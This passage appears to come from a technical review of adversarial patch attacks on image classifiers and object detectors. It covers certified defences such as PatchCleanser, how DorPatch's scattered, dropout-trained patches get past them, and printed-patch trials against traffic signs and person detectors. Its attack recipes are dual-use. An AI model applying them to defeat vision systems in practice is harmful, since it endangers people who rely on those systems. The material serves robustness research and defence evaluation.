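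In the same test, Segment and Complete lowered the detector's score compared with no defence, by 0.7 points for rectangles, 3.9 for ellipses and 2.5 for diamonds. The mismatch in shape may have contributed, but the defence also failed on rectangles, and Wu, Yang and colleagues used a segmenter trained on a different kind of image. In their face-recognition tests, they also noticed that a large completed square can cover the eyes or nose that the network needs to identify someone.

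### Unusual shapes and optimised shapes

The researchers chose the star, lightning bolt and diamond outlines in advance, and the attacker optimised only the texture. These tests show whether a defence depends on patches being square, but they give little evidence of how it would handle an outline that an algorithm has shaped to exploit its weaknesses. Of the defences described here, only LGS and DW were tested against such a patch, in the DAPatch experiments.

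Adaptive attacks on the other defences suggest what such an outline would have to overcome. Li and colleagues let the attacker choose a target label that the network already ranked highly, so that the label's rank would not fall far when TaintRadar covered the patch. Detection dropped to 68.4 per cent for patches tailored to one type of image, well below the rates for stars and lightning bolts, so knowing the defence again helped the attacker more than using an odd shape.

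In other attempts, fooling the network conflicted with staying hidden. To evade Jujutsu, a patch must determine the network's answer while having little measurable influence on it. Square patches optimised for both goals succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99 per cent against undefended networks. A free outline would give the attacker more ways to balance the two goals, but they would still conflict.

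Segment and Complete looks like the easiest of these defences to attack with an optimised outline. Liu, Levine and colleagues already compute approximate gradients through the segmenter for their adaptive attacks. An attacker could use the same gradients to adjust DAPatch's ray lengths, adding a loss term that rewards pixels the segmenter fails to mark. The rays would then grow where the segmenter misses the patch, and the finished patch would be too irregular for shape completion to repair the mask. The defender could respond by training the segmenter on deformable patches as well as squares.

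## Do certified defences hold when the patch can take any shape?

Most of these defences are empirical. They have withstood particular attacks, but a better attack may still break them, as adaptive attacks broke LGS and DW. A certified defence proves, for a given image, that no patch within a stated set can change the label. As *PatchGuard* (2020) points out, this guarantee holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The attacker can still succeed on images for which the proof fails, or with a patch outside the set, and a patch with a free outline may fall outside it.

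### What a certificate covers

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes a certified defence as two procedures. The inference procedure labels images while the system is in use. The certification procedure runs only during evaluation, on test images with known labels, and gives a lower bound on performance against any patch in the set the defence covers. For classifiers, the usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which certification succeeds.

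Most studies certify classifiers against one square patch of a given size, anywhere in the image, with any pixel values. As Chiang and colleagues note, a proof for squares also covers every other shape that fits inside, because the attacker need not change every pixel in the square. This includes shapes with dents, spikes or holes.

### Two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, built a defence that works with any image classifier. It hides part of the image behind a blank mask and classifies what remains. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the masks must be large and numerous enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and the mask width m are

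s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, with six positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64. The program therefore uses 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, each hiding about 8 per cent of the image.

In the first round, the program classifies all 36 masked copies and returns their label if they agree. If they disagree, a second round takes each copy whose label differs from the majority, keeps its mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the copy's label stays the same under every added mask, the program returns that label. If no minority label does, it returns the majority label.

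The proof requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it does, and an attacker then adds a patch:

- At least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the 36 copies cannot all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
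- If the correct label is in the minority, the copy in which the mask hides the patch keeps that label under every second mask, so the program returns it.

PatchCleanser needs 666 classifications to check one image, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. Using the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, it classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

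### The window that encloses the patch

This proof requires only a mask that hides every altered pixel, so whether it applies depends on the size of the window that encloses the patch, not on the patch's area.

At the 2 per cent budget, the white patches that Chen and colleagues optimised covered 1.618 per cent of the image on average, which is less than a 32 × 32 square. Their convex hulls covered 4.110 per cent, or about 2,062 pixels. Any square that contains a patch also contains its hull, so a patch with these average areas needs an enclosing square at least 46 pixels wide, or 52 if the hull is round. A certificate for 32-pixel squares does not cover such a patch, although the patch has fewer pixels than the square.

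The proof still applies to a 46-pixel patch if one of the 64-pixel masks covers it entirely. For a 46 × 46 square, this happens at about 41 per cent of possible positions. An attacker who knows the masks can choose a position where no mask covers the whole patch.

The defender can certify against a larger square, which reduces certified accuracy fairly little for moderately dented shapes. With ViT-B/16, certified accuracy is 59.0 per cent for a 39-pixel square and 46.1 per cent for a 64-pixel one, so it should be about 55 per cent for a 46-pixel square if the decline is steady. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes. Long shapes reduce certified accuracy much more. An 8 × 128 strip requires a window 128 pixels wide, and certified accuracy is already only 20.5 per cent at 112 pixels.

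### Proofs for other shapes

A defender can also add masks with other proportions. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who can use any upright rectangle covering at most 1 per cent of the image, from a 22 × 22 square to a line across the whole image. They showed that every such patch fits inside at least one of six rectangles, ranging from 5 × 224 through 23 × 38 to 224 × 5, and built masks for all six.

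On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy fell from 68.2 per cent for square patches covering 1 per cent of the image to 49.8 per cent for all rectangular patches of that area. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset, it fell only from 96.6 to 91.8 per cent.

Even this larger set would probably miss many deformable patches. At the 1 per cent budget, the white outlines had an average hull of about 1,055 pixels. Only two of the six rectangles contain that many pixels, and those are 5 pixels wide and stretch across the whole image. A single larger square would suit a dented but compact patch better than these rectangles, which suit strips.

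Chiang and colleagues tested other shapes with an earlier type of proof. Their program lets every pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1, then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could reach. If the correct label's lowest score is higher than every other label's highest score, no texture can change the answer. The program repeats this calculation for every position of the patch.

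They trained networks to resist squares, then repeated the proof for other shapes with the same number of pixels, except that some rectangles had slightly more. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

| Images | Pixels in patch | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
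| MNIST | 16 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

Protection against squares carried over well to diamonds and parallelograms. On MNIST it carried over poorly to lines, perhaps because a 25-pixel line nearly spans a 28-pixel image and can cut through a whole digit. The results for each shape are guarantees rather than estimates from attacks. However, all the shapes were convex. Chiang and colleagues also thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

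### DAPatch against two certified defences

The certified defences that Chen and colleagues attacked with DAPatch also depend on how far a patch extends. *PatchGuard* uses a network in which each internal feature depends on a small window of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. If each window is 17 pixels wide and neighbouring windows start 8 pixels apart, a 32 × 32 square can touch at most 36 windows, while an 8 × 128 strip of the same area can touch 54.

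Derandomized Smoothing, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, classifies narrow vertical bands of the image separately and takes a vote. With 224 overlapping bands, each 25 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch 56 of them, and the winning label is safe if it leads by more than 112 votes. For a patch 46 pixels wide, the label needs a lead of more than 140, and for a patch 88 pixels or wider, no lead is large enough. The patch's height makes no difference. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that the defence certifies nothing once a square patch is 96 pixels wide.

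In practice, a free outline gained DAPatch very little against either defence:

| Defence | Wrong before attack | Best fixed shape | DAPatch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 24.8% | 31.3% | 32.7% | +1.4 |
| Derandomized Smoothing | 7.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% | +0.1 |

If each rate comes from 1,000 images, as in the main ImageNet tests, the standard error of the PatchGuard difference is about 2 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance. These error rates do not contradict the proofs, which do not guarantee that every image is safe. The rates also provide little evidence about shapes outside the certified set, because DAPatch's loss does not favour patches that spread beyond a defender's window.

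### DorPatch, an attack designed to leave the set

In *DorPatch* (NDSS 2024), He, Ma and colleagues designed an attack to evade certified defences. The name is short for "distributed and occlusion-robust patch". The attacker has white-box access to the classifier but doesn't know of any defence or its settings. The attacker can alter pixels anywhere in the image, up to a total area budget, and the pixels need not be connected. He, Ma and colleagues argue that real attackers have this freedom because they can use several stickers.

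The attack uses partial knowledge of the defence. Its training imitates a defence that masks parts of the image, but requires neither the size nor the position of the masks.

#### Choosing where the pieces go

DorPatch searches over a pixel mask, but in tiles of 7 × 7 pixels, so that every piece is large enough to cut out. A 224 × 224 image contains 1,024 tiles, and a budget of 3 per cent pays for 30 of them. The program minimises

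L_adv + λ₁ · L_grp + λ₂ · L_den + λ₃ · L_str

while keeping the total change to the image below a limit. L_adv is low when the attack succeeds, and the other three terms control the patch's size, spread and appearance.

L_grp is a group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole groups of numbers to zero together. For each tile, the program squares the 49 mask values, adds them up and takes the square root, then sums the results over all tiles. If every value in a tile is v, the tile adds 7v to the penalty. The downward pull on v stays constant as v shrinks, so unneeded tiles go all the way to zero. A plain sum of squares would add 49v², whose pull fades as v approaches zero, and would leave many tiles with small nonzero values.

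L_den keeps the patch spread out by dividing the image into an 8 × 8 grid and penalising differences in the number of patch pixels per cell. L_str favours smooth or edge-like changes in visually busy places, which makes the pieces harder to notice.

The most important component is image dropout, which is separate from the loss terms. At every step, the program makes 128 copies of the patched image, blanks out random squares covering between 1.5 and 12 per cent of each, and optimises the attack on all the copies together. Using one square per copy prepares the patch for a single round of masking, while using two prepares it for both rounds.

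#### Two stages

As in DAPatch, the mask must be binary at the end but is easier to optimise while its values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The first stage optimises this soft mask and the texture together. The program multiplies λ₁ by 1.2 while the attack works, which shrinks the patch, and divides it by 1.3 when the attack fails. It then adds up the mask values in each tile and keeps the tiles with the highest totals until the budget runs out. The second stage fixes these tiles and optimises only the texture. Each stage takes up to 5,000 steps, compared with 100 for the whole DAPatch attack.

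An untargeted attack needs one more step, because different masks might produce different wrong labels, and the disagreement would trigger PatchCleanser's second round. Partway through the first stage, the program finds the most common wrong label across the masked copies and targets it from then on.

He and colleagues also tried a more rigorous solver that alternates between optimising the mask and the texture. With a 12 per cent patch, it lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy almost as much as the two-stage method did, but it produced far fewer wrong labels that passed the certification check.

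#### Results against PatchCleanser

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet classified correctly before the attack. He and colleagues compared their attack with Karmon and colleagues' single-patch method, LaVAN, and with RP2, a 2018 method that produces scattered stickers. The table gives the results as percentages, with PatchCleanser set to protect against a square of the same area as the attack. The last column shows the share of images that received a wrong label and also passed the certification check.

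| Area | Attack | Correct, no defence | Correct, PatchCleanser | Wrong label certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Single patch (LaVAN) | 6.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| 3% | Scattered stickers (RP2) | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0.8 |
| 3% | DorPatch | 4.4 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| 6% | Single patch (LaVAN) | 1.2 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| 6% | Scattered stickers (RP2) | 0.0 | 38.1 | 0.4 |
| 6% | DorPatch | 0.8 | 1.2 | 69.7 |
| 12% | Single patch (LaVAN) | 0.0 | 81.6 | 0.0 |
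| 12% | Scattered stickers (RP2) | 0.0 | 22.2 | 0.8 |
| 12% | DorPatch | 0.8 | 1.0 | 75.8 |

Larger masks did not help PatchCleanser against a DorPatch covering 3 per cent of the image. It classified 11.2 per cent of images correctly when set for 12 per cent squares, about the same as when set for 3 per cent squares. In targeted attacks with a 3 per cent budget, DorPatch produced the chosen label on 91.0 per cent of images with or without PatchCleanser, but the changes to the image had to be nearly four times as strong.

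He and colleagues say that DorPatch's wrong labels passed PatchCleanser's check about as often as the defence certifies clean images, or more often. For patches covering 3 per cent of the image, this comparison is slightly unfair to the defence. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser certifies 50.0 per cent of all clean ImageNet photographs, whereas DorPatch's 49.8 per cent is a share of only the photographs that the network originally classified correctly. About 61 per cent of those would be certifiable without a patch. The larger patches do exceed the rate for clean images.

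#### Why scattered stickers are not enough

RP2 spreads its stickers too widely for one mask to cover them all, but PatchCleanser still recovered the correct label for over half the images at 3 per cent. The stickers work together, so when a mask covers a few of them, the rest often fail to fool the classifier.

DorPatch also fails against PatchCleanser without image dropout. When He and colleagues removed dropout from a 3 per cent attack, PatchCleanser's accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to between 86.7 and 89.8 per cent, almost the same as against a single patch, and no wrong label passed the check. Removing the density term barely changed accuracy, but with the defence set for 12 per cent squares, it reduced the share of wrong labels that passed from 38.1 to 26.9 per cent. Spreading the patch out makes the attack possible, but most of its effect comes from training the patch to survive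 the loss of any part.

The experiments do not show how much choosing the tiles' positions helps, because they lack a control with the same number of tiles in random places and the same dropout. A random arrangement might do nearly as well.

#### Other defences and printed patches

PatchCleanser can apply two masks at once, which should help against a patch in several pieces. When Xiang and colleagues configured it for two squares, each covering 1 per cent of the image, it certified 45.8 per cent of 500 ImageNet photographs, compared with 63.2 per cent for one square covering 2 per cent. With 36 mask positions there are 630 pairs of masks, and two full rounds of masking would require about 198,000 classifications per image, so He and colleagues ran only one round. This raised accuracy against a DorPatch covering 3 per cent of the image to only about 16 per cent, because two masks cannot hide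 30 scattered tiles.

DorPatch also worked against LGS and DW, though it was not optimised against either. At a 3 per cent budget, accuracy was 35.9 per cent with LGS and 19.6 per cent with DW, compared with more than 98 per cent against single patches that were also not optimised against the defence. Adversarial training on rectangles gave some protection. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against rectangles covering 12 per cent of the image kept 64.7 per cent accuracy against DorPatch at a 1.5 per cent budget, but only 29.6 per cent at 3 per cent and 0.9 per cent at 12 per cent.

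In a physical test, He and colleagues stuck two printed ImageNet photographs of street signs to a wall and attached printed patches with a 12 per cent budget. They filmed them with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and under varied lighting, and tested 1,000 frames. The classifier labelled no frames correctly without PatchCleanser and 1.4 to 2.4 per cent correctly with it, depending on the defence's setting. With a single square patch designed to be inconspicuous, it labelled 16.0 per cent of frames correctly without the defence and 66.4 to 91.4 per cent with it.

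The test shows that a scattered patch can still work after being printed and cut out, but both targets were flat photographs and the camera was close. Preparing the DorPatch took about 30 minutes, compared with 5 for the single square. The attack also depends on access to the model. A 6 per cent DorPatch made for one network fooled a different one on only 45.3 per cent of images.

### How a wrong label can pass the check

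PatchCleanser's theorem assumes that some mask hides the entire patch. No mask hides a DorPatch, so DorPatch does not refute the theorem. A DorPatch spreads over nearly the whole image, so preparing PatchCleanser for a window large enough to contain it is not practical. When PatchCleanser is set for a 192-pixel square, accuracy on clean images drops to 0.1 per cent.

The certified wrong labels come from using the check in a way its designers did not intend. Xiang and colleagues apply it to clean test images whose true labels they know, and say they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. An image from a camera has no true label attached, so anyone who wants to certify it has to use the network's own prediction instead and check whether that prediction stays the same under every pair of masks.

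If a patched image passes certification, the theorem still correctly guarantees that no further patch of the permitted size can change its label, but that label was already wrong. DorPatch deliberately makes the wrong label stable by training the patch with image dropout, so that the label survives two masks.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the clean image was certifiable, a patch within the set cannot make the network agree on a wrong label across all the masked images. At least one mask hides the patch completely, and the result is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the network gives the correct label. The proof does not protect images that were uncertifiable when clean, because the network may misclassify them under a mask even without a patch.

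### What later defences assume

The same proof shows that PatchCleanser can never certify a patched image, even when it restores the correct label, because the classifier labels the full image and one of its masked copies differently. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to certify both clean and patched images.

MRCert first tests whether the image keeps its label under every pair of masks. If any pair changes the label, the program looks for one mask under which the label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and returns that label. To certify a patched image, it requires the label to stay the same under any three further masks. Among ImageNet photographs misclassified after a real attack, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1 per cent when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8 per cent when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser,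 certified none of them.

These guarantees assume that each image is either clean or contains one square patch of bounded size. If an image with a scattered patch kept its wrong label under any three masks, it would pass MRCert's check as clean. He and colleagues trained DorPatch with at most two blanked-out squares per copy of the image, so it might fail against three, but an attacker could train with more.

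*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the patch is one solid rectangle of known size, and leaves unknown sizes to future work. The defence uses a single round of masking, in which a fixed number of masks, usually six, cover the patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the masked copies different labels and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. For square patches covering 2 per cent of the image, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser.

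That figure should be treated with caution because none of the paper's four theorems proves that the counting rule always picks the correct label. They concern only how many masks are necessary and whether the masks hide the patch. If an attacker lets the correct label appear seven times and makes one wrong label appear exactly six times, the rule returns the wrong label. PatchCleanser needs its second round to rule out this kind of manipulation. The saving in time is also smaller than it looks. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, more than the 666 classifications that PatchCleanser needs to certify an image.

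Some defences only raise an alarm, which is easier to guarantee than a correct label. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes a program that moves a blank region across the image and looks for a cluster of positions where the label changes, which suggests that the region has hidden a patch. In a comparison by Xiang and colleagues, this approach with the same masks certified up to 74.3 per cent of ImageNet images against square patches covering 2 per cent of the image. However, an attacker can set off the alarm at will and so prevent the system from giving any answer.

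*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests a newer certified detector with real patch attacks of several sizes and reports success rates above 80 per cent in every case. A detector that relies on differences between the labels of masked copies would still miss a DorPatch whenever the classifier gives every copy the same wrong label.

Neither CertMask nor MRCert cites DorPatch or reports a test against scattered patches. The DorPatch paper suggests three responses: adversarial training on DorPatches, which would take a lot of computation; reading the text on traffic signs as a second check; and preventing attackers from obtaining the model.

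### Counting pixels instead of windows

A proof that limits only the number of altered pixels can cover any arrangement of them, whether a square, a star or a scatter of dots. Chiang and colleagues included a preliminary version in their 2020 paper. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changing k pixels can shift a neuron in the network's first layer by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring their signs. Their method uses that range for the first layer and calculates the later layers as before.

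Proofs that cover patches of any shape exist only for very small pixel budgets. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues certified 25.6 per cent of images against any 10 altered pixels, which is about 1 per cent of a 32 × 32 image. Random Ablation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2019, certified 45.0 per cent, with 78.3 per cent accuracy on clean images. The smallest DorPatch that He and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 had a budget of 1.5 per cent of the image, or about 15 pixels.

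## Do shaped patches still work when printed and photographed?

In digital tests, the attacker controls every pixel under the patch exactly. A real patch must be printed, cut out and photographed, and each step changes it. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise as the main problems. Attackers usually compensate by simulating such changes during optimisation, as Brown and colleagues did.

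### From the file to the photograph

Printing and photographing a patch changes its colours. In tests on object detectors, *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a photographed patch was less saturated than the digital original, and that its quality depended heavily on the surroundings and the camera. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on a computer generally fails once printed. To correct for this, the attacker prints a board of reference colours, photographs it, and trains a small network to predict how each colour will come out, then optimises the patch using the predicted colours.

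Inaccurate cutting changes a patch's outline. Suppose a photograph shows 45 centimetres of a desk and the program shrinks it to 224 pixels across, so each pixel covers 2 millimetres. Cutting 1 millimetre inside the line then removes half a pixel all the way round. For a patch with the average area of the white DAPatches at the 3 per cent budget, this removes about 5 per cent of the area of a circle, 10 per cent of a five-pointed star and 25 per cent of an 18-pointed star. Stars lose most at their tips, which are also the hardest parts to cut. DorPatch, which worked in print, largely avoids this problem because its pieces are made of square tiles.

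Viewed from 30 degrees to one side, a flat patch looks 13 per cent narrower but just as tall. A diagonal ray therefore shortens by 6 per cent and turns by about 4 degrees. The texture narrows in the same way, so a tilt can weaken square and circular patches too.

### Which is lost first, colour or fine edges?

Wang and colleagues argue that shape should survive the changes caused by printing and photographing better than texture. If a lamp dims, the patch and its surroundings darken together, but the edge between them stays where it was. Wang and colleagues report no physical test of this argument.

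The opposing argument is that cameras preserve broad areas of colour better than fine edges, and an optimised outline may depend on its fine edges. For example, if a slight blur replaces each pixel's value with half its own value plus a quarter of the value of the neighbour on each side, a white line one pixel wide loses half its contrast with the background, while the middle of a stripe three pixels wide loses none.

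Shao tested both kinds of change on two ordinary textured patches, each 70 × 70 pixels, or almost 10 per cent of the image. Both were meant to make a ResNet-50 give a chosen label. One could use the full range of brightness, while the other was limited to about a quarter of it.

| Change to the patch | ASR, full range | ASR, limited range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Same shift in every pixel | 90.8% | 75.3% |
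| Random colour drift of 10% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Random colour drift of 20% | 83.3% | 27.3% |
| Slight blur (3 × 3 pixels) | 47.8% | 10.1% |

These results weaken the first argument, because changes in colour hardly affected a texture with strong contrast. They lend some support to the second, because a blur too slight to hide the pattern almost halved the success rate. However, Shao applied the changes digitally and did not vary the outline, so the test shows only that fine detail in a texture is fragile. Fine detail in an outline may be just as fragile, though this does not necessarily apply to a broad outline.

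An attack using shadows suggests that broad outlines can still fool a classifier when photographed. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used cardboard to cast a polygonal shadow on a traffic sign. The attacker chooses only where the shadow's corners fall, by trial and error, and cannot add texture. In digital tests, triangular shadows fooled two sign classifiers on 98.2 and 90.5 per cent of images. Nine-sided shadows did slightly better, but the researchers kept to triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural and are harder to produce.

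Zhong and colleagues then filmed real signs with a camera moving towards them. Outdoors, the classifier mislabelled all 220 frames of a speed limit sign. Indoors, with a flashlight, it mislabelled 95 to 100 per cent of the frames for each of four signs. Five signs are a small sample, despite the many frames. A shadow is also not quite a patch, because it darkens the surface beneath it instead of replacing it, and the study set no limit on its area. The attack also depends heavily on the lighting, because it requires one strong light source.

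### Fifty photographs of everyday objects

Chen and colleagues tested DAPatch on objects from 10 ImageNet classes, including envelopes, pens and rulers. They took five photographs for each class, with the object placed differently each time. For each scene, they

1. photographed the object with an iPhone 12;
2. optimised an untargeted patch for that photograph, with a 5 per cent area budget;
3. printed the patch on an office printer and placed it beside the object;
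4. photographed the scene again and classified the new picture.

They also added a total variation loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smoother patterns.

Without a patch, the classifier mislabelled 8 of the 50 original photographs (16 per cent). The last column of the table excludes those 8, assuming that the classifier still mislabelled them with a patch.

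| Patch | Camera angle | Lighting | ASR | Correct photographs fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPatch | Head-on | Middle | 60% | 22 of 42 |
| DAPatch | 30° to one side | Middle | 40% | 12 of 42 |
| DAPatch | 30° to the other side | Middle | 44% | 14 of 42 |
| DAPatch | Head-on | Low | 56% | 20 of 42 |
| DAPatch | Head-on | High | 60% | 22 of 42 |
| Fixed shape, method of Brown and colleagues | Head-on | Middle | 34% | 9 of 42 |
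| Fixed shape, PS-GAN | Head-on | Middle | 44% | 14 of 42 |
| White DAPatch | Not stated | Not stated | 30% | 7 of 42 |

The shaped patch worked in print, but much less reliably than on a computer. At the same budget, Chen and colleagues' digital patches succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on all seven ordinary networks. Printing may not explain the whole drop, because the digital patches were placed at random and could cover part of the object, while the printed ones lay beside it.

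The white patch provides a rough test of the claim that shape survives printing and photography better than texture. It fooled the networks on 27 to 36 per cent of images digitally, depending on the network, and on 17 per cent of the initially correct photographs when printed. The textured patch fell from at least 98 per cent to 52. Both lost roughly half their success, so there is no sign in this trial that an outline alone survives better. The trial also had no plain white square or circle for comparison, so some of the white patch's seven successes might have come from putting any piece of white paper beside the object.

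#### How much can 50 photographs show?

With 50 photographs, a success rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The range within two standard errors is 46 to 74 per cent.

The 26-point lead over the patch made by Brown and colleagues' method is 2.7 standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 16-point lead over PS-GAN is only 1.6 standard errors. Comparing the patches scene by scene could reduce the uncertainty in these leads, but Chen and colleagues give only totals. However, five photographs from one class are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than these standard errors.

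Both leads are much bigger than in the digital tests, where DAPatch and the best fixed shape tied at the 5 per cent budget. This may be because the digital attacks almost always succeeded, while photography made the task hard enough for a better patch to succeed more often. But the trial used one print per scene and did not control for placement, so a few patches that happened to be in better spots could also have widened the gap.

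The drop at an angle is at the edge of what the trial can detect. The fall from 60 to 40 per cent is just over two standard errors, and the fall to 44 per cent is less. Chen and colleagues accept that DAPatch is less robust to angle and attribute this to the distortion of its shape. They add that it still outperforms other attacks, but they report results for the fixed shapes only from the front, where PS-GAN did at least as well as DAPatch did from the side. Without a square patch photographed at 30 degrees, we can't tell whether the attack weakened because the tilt distorted the outline, the texture or both.

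Results at the three light levels differed by only two photographs, but the paper does not say whether the same print had to work at all three. In the paper's examples, light and shadow stayed the same between the first photograph and the second. If Chen and colleagues made a new patch for each level, the result shows that the method works in both dim and bright rooms, but not that a single patch still works when the light changes.

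Each patch was made for one photographed scene, so the attacker has to photograph the object, run the optimisation with full access to the classifier, print the patch and return with it before anything in the scene moves. The universal patch of Brown and colleagues can be made in advance, without photographing the scene. In a similarly small trial of printed patches with fixed outlines, Dutta and Zhang photographed five kinds of object five times each from various viewpoints and reported an average success rate of 70 per cent. The two trials used different patches and objects, so their success rates can't be compared directly.

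### Cutting and angle in detector tests

Researchers have measured the effects of cutting and angle more closely on object detectors. Wei and colleagues, whose cross-modal patch hides a person from an ordinary and an infrared camera at once, simulated errors in making and attaching it. The original success rate was 73.3 per cent. Removing 5 per cent of the patch lowered the rate by 5 percentage points, and removing 10 per cent lowered it by 12.5. Placing the complete patch 3 pixels out of position lowered the rate by 9 points, and 5 pixels lowered it by 18.

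These patches had smooth outlines. Cutting errors may matter more for DAPatch's sharper edges, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Yong and colleagues measured this.

Wei and colleagues cut the shapes from white aerogel, an insulating material, with scissors and attached them to a person's clothes with Velcro. They filmed about 200 frames in each condition. The patch hid the person from both detectors in 73.5 per cent of frames from the front, 67 per cent at 15 degrees and 46.5 per cent at 30 degrees. The 27-point drop at 30 degrees is similar to DAPatch's, although Wei's patches had no texture. On a vehicle, however, the same method's success rate fell by only 12 or 13 points at 30 degrees.

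Optimising the shape for several angles raised the average success rate by about 30 percentage points. The program warped the mask to imitate views from the left and right, and scored each candidate by the view in which it worked worst. The new patches tended to spread towards both sides of the body, perhaps because a patch in the middle shrinks to a narrow strip when the person turns. The published DAPatch algorithm optimises for a single view, but an attacker could average its gradients over several tilted views, since tilting the mask is a smooth operation.

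### A foil shape and an infrared camera

In 2026, Yong and colleagues optimised one of their Fourier outlines against YOLOv3 on a single image and cut it from fibreglass insulation faced with aluminium foil. They had limited the outline to six harmonics partly because more complicated shapes are harder to cut. During optimisation, the program shifted the patch by up to 10 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, resized it by up to 10 per cent and varied its grey level.

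A person carrying the patch then walked towards the camera from 45 metres away to 15. The table gives the success rate at three confidence thresholds:

| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The patch usually lowered the detector's confidence without preventing detection. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the detector still found the person at least 89 per cent of the time at every distance tested.

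The attack became stronger with distance, although the patch covered fewer pixels. If it depended mainly on fine edges, it should have weakened. Yong and colleagues suggest that the detector picks up more detail of the person at close range. A distant person is also harder to detect without a patch, so the patch's own contribution at long range is uncertain. In their demonstrations, the detector confidently found a second person who had no patch, but they do not report that person's detection rate at each distance.

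Success rates varied widely in further tests at 20 metres, again at a threshold of 0.5. The patch succeeded 98 per cent of the time with different clothing and 96 per cent at night, but 74 per cent when the person moved, 48 per cent when the camera shook and 44 per cent when the camera moved. All of these are higher than the 31 per cent for 15 to 25 metres in the walking test. The walking figure averages over a range of distances, and the patch may have failed mostly at the shorter ones, but the contrast shows how much a filmed success rate depends on the set-up.

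For classifiers, the trial suggests that an outline with limited fine detail can survive cutting, movement and a change of distance. It provides little evidence about the effects of ink or room lighting, because an infrared camera records heat. It also can't be used to predict a success rate, because a patch that lowers a classifier's confidence in the correct label still fails if that label ranks first.
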